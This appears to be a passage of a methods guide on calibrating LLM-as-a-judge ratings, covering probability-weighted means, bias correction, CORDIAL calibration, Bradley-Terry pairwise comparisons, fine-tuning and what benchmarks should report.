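As with the two film reviews in the first section, greedy decoding gives both answers a 4, but their probability-weighted means differ (the first answer's is 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.95). The mean assumes equal steps between levels, whereas the last column avoids that assumption and suits a project with a pass mark of 4.

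The mean rating is more accurate than the most likely rating almost entirely because it breaks ties. Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate pairs of answers from 1 to 9 without written reasoning. On RewardBench, both answers had the same most likely rating in 17% of the pairs. The mean picked the better answer in 72% of those ties, compared with 50% for guessing. Breaking ties therefore added about 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 percentage points to accuracy, out of a total gain of 4.0 points (from 84.0% to 88.0%). Llama 3.1 8B tied on 35% of the pairs and gained 7.1 points. When there was no tie, the mean and the most likely rating were about equally accurate.

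Adding levels to the scale does not have the same effect. With 99 levels, GPT-4o's most likely levels still tied in 20% of the pairs, probably because of bunching, and its accuracy with greedy decoding fell to 81.7%.

Written reasoning narrows a judge's distribution over ratings, so taking the mean helps less. When the judges scored answers one or two at a time, the mean was more accurate without reasoning in most comparisons. However, the models tested are old, and many newer ones reason before every answer, so the probabilities of their final token may add little.

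Taking the mean does not correct a judge's general leniency. If a judge's probabilities are shifted up by half a level, the mean will be half a level too high.

### Obtaining the probabilities, or estimating them

*CTRL-Rec* (2025), a study of recommender systems, describes a simple way to compute a rating on a scale from 1 to 5. The program reads the probabilities of the five digits, checks that they add up to more than 0.9, divides each by their sum and computes the mean rating. A low sum would indicate that the model was likely to write something other than a score.

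The method works best when every level of the scale is a single token. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) stopped their scale at 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens. Yes-or-no judgements need a similar calculation. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no".

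According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek return only the 20 most probable tokens rather than the full distribution. With GPT-4o, Licht and colleagues found that at least one of the nine levels was typically missing for over 90% of texts. The resulting error is limited because a missing token can't be more probable than any of the 20 returned, so its probability is below 5%, and usually far below.

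If the provider returns no probabilities, the designer can run the prompt several times at a temperature above zero and average the scores. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) does this with eight scores from a single request. Eight may be too few for close cases. For the two answers in the table, averaging eight scores each would fail to put the second answer ahead about one time in eight. With 32 scores each, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

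*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested the same idea on the next word in ordinary text. With the small model OLMo-7B, the correlation rose from 0.71 with one sample to 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16.

When a model reasons before giving a rating, averaging repeated samples is better in one respect than reading the probabilities from a single run: it includes the variation that comes from the model writing new reasoning each time, which the final token's probabilities miss.

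Expected scores also help when a project combines several judges. In *JudgeMoE*, a combination that used only the final scores reached a mean rank correlation of 0.263, and adding the expected scores raised it to 0.367. More detailed summaries of the probabilities brought it to 0.378, but this further gain could be due to chance.

### Removing a preference for certain numbers

A model asked for a random number from 1 to 5 should choose each number about equally often. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) uses departures from this even distribution to correct ratings.

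1. Write 100 versions of a request for a random number within the range of the scale, and keep the ten that the model finds most predictable as text.
2. Read the probability of each level under each prompt, and average over the ten prompts to get $P_{\text{random}}(y)$.
3. Compute a correction for each level, where $U(y)$ is the same for every level (one third on a scale with three levels):

$$B(y) = \ln U(y) - \ln P_{\text{random}}(y)$$

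4. When the judge rates a text, add the correction to the logit $\ell(y)$ of each level, convert the results back to probabilities, and take the mean:

$$\tilde{P}(y) = \text{softmax}\bigl(\ell(y) + \lambda B(y)\bigr)$$

Softmax converts logits to probabilities as described in the first section, here at temperature 1. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and the researchers chose it using texts with human ratings.

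Suppose a model favours 3 on a three-level scale. With $\lambda = 1$, the rule is equivalent to dividing each probability by $P_{\text{random}}$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number probabilities | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | |
| Correction $B$ | +0.51 | +0.51 | -0.59 | |
| Judge's probabilities for a text | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.40 |
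| Corrected, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.10 |
| Corrected, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 2.24 |

The most likely level changes from 3 to 2, even at half strength.

Asato and colleagues measured the preference for certain numbers with the plain request alone and again with the rating instructions placed before it. Adding the instructions changed the preferred numbers considerably. For some models, changing the range of the scale also had a considerable effect, so a designer has to measure the preference with the exact scale in use.

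The tests used five open models with at most 14 billion parameters, all now old. The table gives the average rank correlation with human ratings. Its last column shows results for contextual calibration, an older method that measures the preference by having the judge rate an empty input such as "N/A".

| Task | Uncorrected | Plain request | With task instructions | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
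| Helpfulness of answers | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |

Most models gained less than these averages. On sentence similarity, most of the improvement came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47 with the task instructions. Without Llama, the average gain falls from 0.096 to about 0.02. On relatedness, Llama and Gemma 2 9B improved a lot, but the other three models hardly changed.

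The helpfulness task shows the main weakness of the method. Most of the models gave nearly every answer a 3, although 4 was the most common human rating. When they produced random numbers, they seldom chose 3, so the correction made 3 even more likely. A model can evidently overuse a number when rating answers without overusing it elsewhere.

Choosing the strength $\lambda$ is also difficult. When the researchers allowed values up to 10 instead of 1, the average correlation on summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the best value on the texts used for tuning was not the best on the others. Tuning used between 208 and 1,500 human-rated texts, depending on the task. Contextual calibration requires no human-rated texts and did better on two of the four tasks, so it seems more sensible to try first.

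### Calibrating on a few human ratings

A designer who has human ratings can use them to correct the judge directly. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) describes three common errors. The table shows how each would affect the ratings of texts that deserve a 2, a 3 and a 4.

| Error | Judge's ratings | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 3, 4, 5 | Subtract 1 |
| Gain | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | Double the distance from 3 |
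| Concentration | 2, 3, 4 on average, but with far too much certainty about each text | Spread the probability over neighbouring levels |

A common alternative is to mix the judge's probabilities with the overall share of texts at each level. This can't correct an offset. If the judge puts all its probability on 4 whenever a text deserves a 5, the mixture will never give 5 a higher probability than the overall share of texts at that level.

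CORDIAL numbers the levels from 0 and works as follows.

1. Divide the judge's logits by a temperature $\tau$ to reduce its overconfidence, which gives a probability $q(y)$ for each level. (In the tests, the judges gave their preferred level an average probability of 0.92 to 0.96.)
2. Replace each level $y$ with a bell-shaped distribution centred on $c = sy + d$, where $s$ corrects the gain, $d$ corrects the offset and $\kappa$ sets how narrow the bell is:

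$$G(z \mid c) = \frac{e^{-\kappa(z-c)^2}}{\sum_v e^{-\kappa(v-c)^2}}$$

3. Mix the result with the overall share $\pi(z)$ of labelled texts at each level, using a weight $\rho$:

$$\hat{p}(z) = \rho\sum_y q(y)\,G(z \mid sy+d) + (1-\rho)\,\pi(z)$$

4. Estimate the five numbers $\tau$, $d$, $s$, $\kappa$ and $\rho$ from the labelled texts. Since a few labels can't determine them precisely, average the predictions over 300 plausible sets of values.
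5. Combine several versions of this correction with three standard calibration methods, giving more weight to those that best predict labelled texts left out of the fitting.

Suppose a judge is certain that a review deserves a 4 out of 5. With $\kappa = 1$, $s = 1$, $\rho = 1$ and no offset, step 3 gives level 4 a probability of 0.57 and levels 3 and 5 a probability of 0.21 each. If the labels show that the judge rates half a level too low, the offset is $d = 0.5$, and levels 4 and 5 get 0.47 each.

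The researchers tested this on star ratings of reviews in three product categories and on the sentiment of transcribed speech, rated on a seven-level scale. The table gives the log loss with 20 labels for the main judge, Qwen2.5 7B. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct level, so lower is better. A loss of 0.47 corresponds to a typical probability of 62%, and a loss of 1.34 to one of 26%.

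| Method | Music | Beauty | Software | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.34 | 2.05 | 2.09 | 5.81 |
| Temperature only | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.68 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 2.02 |
| CORDIAL | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.33 |

CORDIAL had the lowest loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 settings, which covered four judges and 5 to 100 labels. The temperature alone achieves most of the improvement over the raw judge, so much of that improvement comes from reducing overconfidence.

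Dirichlet calibration can learn any pattern of errors, but it needs 30 parameters for five rating levels. With $n$ labels, each parameter adds about $1/(2n)$ to the loss, so with 20 labels, 30 parameters add about 0.75 and five parameters add about 0.125. Dirichlet calibration clearly overtook CORDIAL only at 500 to 2,000 labels, depending on the dataset.

The benefit is smaller for someone who needs only a single rating per text. When Wang and colleagues put the same 20 to 100 labelled texts into the prompt as examples, the judge's accuracy ranged from 6 points below CORDIAL's to 2 points above it, but its log loss was 2.3 to 3.3 times as high. Examples in the prompt may therefore be enough for sorting texts into levels, but decisions that depend on probabilities need calibration.

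CORDIAL also largely preserves the order of the judge's ratings. This is a useful safeguard, because Dirichlet calibration often reversed neighbouring levels when there were 20 labels. But because the order changes so little, CORDIAL can correct averages and pass rates without helping much to find the best of several answers. It also doesn't stop a rating from changing between identical runs.

The labels have to come from the same task, and each notation needs its own correction. A project that has used both digits and letters could fit one correction for each to convert both sets of ratings to the human scale.

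The same approach can combine several judges. Combining four models gave a lower loss than using Qwen2.5 7B alone in all 28 settings tested. However, Llama 3.1 8B alone did better than the combination on transcribed speech with 10 or 20 labels.

A designer without token probabilities can still estimate the offset from the final ratings. Suppose a judge rates 20 texts 0.4 levels higher than people do on average, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% margin is about 0.37, so the true offset could be from almost nothing to nearly 0.8. With 100 texts, the margin falls to about 0.16. Subtracting the offset will also push some ratings off the end of the scale, so it works better for correcting an average than individual ratings.

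### Comparing texts in pairs

A judge that compares two texts can't bunch its ratings at 4. A Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores. If texts $i$ and $j$ have scores $z_i$ and $z_j$, the probability that $i$ wins is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i}+e^{z_j}}$$

If A beats B in three of four comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is $\ln 3 = 1.10$ higher than B's. If B beats C equally often, A's score is 2.20 higher than C's, and the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. When no set of scores fits all the results exactly, the software finds the scores that make the results most likely. A text that wins every comparison has no finite best score, so the software has to penalize extreme scores.

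To allow for the effects of labels and order, Licht and colleagues ran each pair of texts in four versions: as it was, with the labels swapped, with the order swapped, and with both swapped. In their example, the model's probability of preferring one particular text was 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651 across the four versions, an average of 0.688.

Averaging the probabilities over both orders before choosing a winner, like averaging the log-odds, keeps information about the strength of a preference that counting verdicts would lose. In Wang and colleagues' study of judgement distributions, averaging the probabilities this way raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

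Licht and colleagues tested pairwise comparisons against direct ratings on three political tasks. The models judged how much fear survey answers expressed about immigration, how negative campaign advertisements were, and how much members of Congress were grandstanding in hearings. Comparisons produced better scores than the single ratings the models wrote, but probability-weighted ratings did as well as comparisons or better. The table gives the rank correlation with scores derived from human comparisons, first for the models' comparisons, then for their weighted ratings. Each prompt included five examples.

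| Model | Fear | Advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.59, 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.56, 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.74, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.61 |

The comparisons did better when measured by the size of the errors in the scores. For all four models, they gave smaller errors on fear and grandstanding, for example 0.16 instead of 0.20 for Qwen2.5 72B on fear. This may be partly because the researchers also used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the human comparisons into reference scores, which would tend to give the model and human scores similarly shaped distributions.

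Comparing pairs also takes many more calls to the model than rating each text once. There are 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 texts. Comparing each text with only 20 others reduces this to 10,000 pairs, but four versions of each pair still require 40,000 calls, compared with 1,000 for the ratings.

So when token probabilities are available, weighted ratings are usually the better choice for scoring many texts. When they aren't, comparisons make more sense, although their advantage may be smaller than in this study, which used probabilities for the comparisons too. Comparisons also suit a direct choice between two answers. In the study of judgement distributions, GPT-4o picked the better answer on RewardBench 90.5% of the time when it compared the two answers and 88.0% when it rated each separately, but the smaller models often did better with separate ratings.

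Bradley-Terry scores are only relative, so they cannot show whether a text is good enough. Adding 1 to every score changes none of the predictions. To set a pass mark, the designer has to include some texts of a known standard in the comparisons.

### Fine-tuning on comparisons

Human comparisons can also train a smaller model to score texts directly. For each pair, the training adjusts the model's scores $r$ to reduce

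$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{higher}}-r_{\text{lower}})}}$$

The training loss is small when the model gives a much higher score to the text that people ranked higher. After training, the model scores each text on its own and outputs the score as a number without writing it in tokens, so the symbols, anchors and order of a rating scale no longer matter.

Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, which is far smaller than the largest models they prompted. The table gives its rank correlation with the human scores.

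| Human comparisons used | Fear | Advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| All (2,729 to 32,308) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Best prompted model | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning helped most on grandstanding, where the prompted models did worst and 500 comparisons were enough for a fine-tuned model to match them. On advertisements, fine-tuning never beat the best prompted model. Newer models might do better when prompted, so a designer should test a current one before fine-tuning.

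Human comparisons contain errors too. Four people rejudged 60 pairs of survey answers that Qwen2.5 72B and earlier human scores had ranked in opposite orders. Without seeing either ranking, they agreed with the model in about two thirds of the pairs and with the human scores in only one. Two of the four were among the researchers, and the pairs were unusually difficult, but the result is a reason to check human labels before correcting a model judge to match them.

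### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Requirement | Cost | Error addressed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted mean | Token probabilities | No extra calls | Ties between texts with the same likeliest level | Ratings that are too high or low |
| Mean of repeated runs | Temperature above zero | Eight or more answers per text | Ties and random variation | Ratings that are too high or low |
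| Random-number correction | Token probabilities, and human ratings to set the strength | About ten extra calls per scale, plus labelling | General preference for certain numbers | Numbers overused only when judging |
| Calibration with CORDIAL | Token probabilities and 20 to 100 human ratings | Labelling | Offset, gain and overconfidence | Most errors in the order of texts |
| Pairwise comparisons | Enough pairs to connect all the texts | Often 40 or more calls per text | Bunching and unclear score levels | No pass mark |
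| Fine-tuning on comparisons | About 500 to 2,000 human comparisons | Labelling and training | Dependence on the notation of the prompt | Errors in the human comparisons |

The weighted mean is the natural first step because it takes almost no extra work. If the designer can get some human ratings, the next step is to compare them with the judge's. If the two differ by a roughly constant amount, the judge's ratings should be calibrated. If the judge puts the texts in the wrong order, clearer criteria or a different judge will probably help more than adjusting the numbers. The designer should leave some human ratings out of the fitting and use them to check whether the correction worked.

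### What to report

*JudgeMoE* recommends that a benchmark report at least the range of the scale, the rule for extracting the score, and whether expected scores came from token probabilities or from written answers. A fuller report would also include:

- the exact text of the prompt, with every score level and anchor in its original order
- the model's full version name, the dates of the runs, and the temperature and reasoning settings
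- the number of runs per text, the repeat agreement, and the number of invalid answers
- the main result on at least one alternative scale, next to the result on the original one
- any correction, with the number of human ratings behind it and the result before correction

A report can give the results on both scales in a few lines. For example, it might state that 62% of 400 answers passed with digits and 59% with letters, and that 9% of the ratings changed between identical runs and 14% between the two notations. A reader can then see that changing the notation moved the pass rate by 3 percentage points, and that random variation could explain most of the changed ratings.
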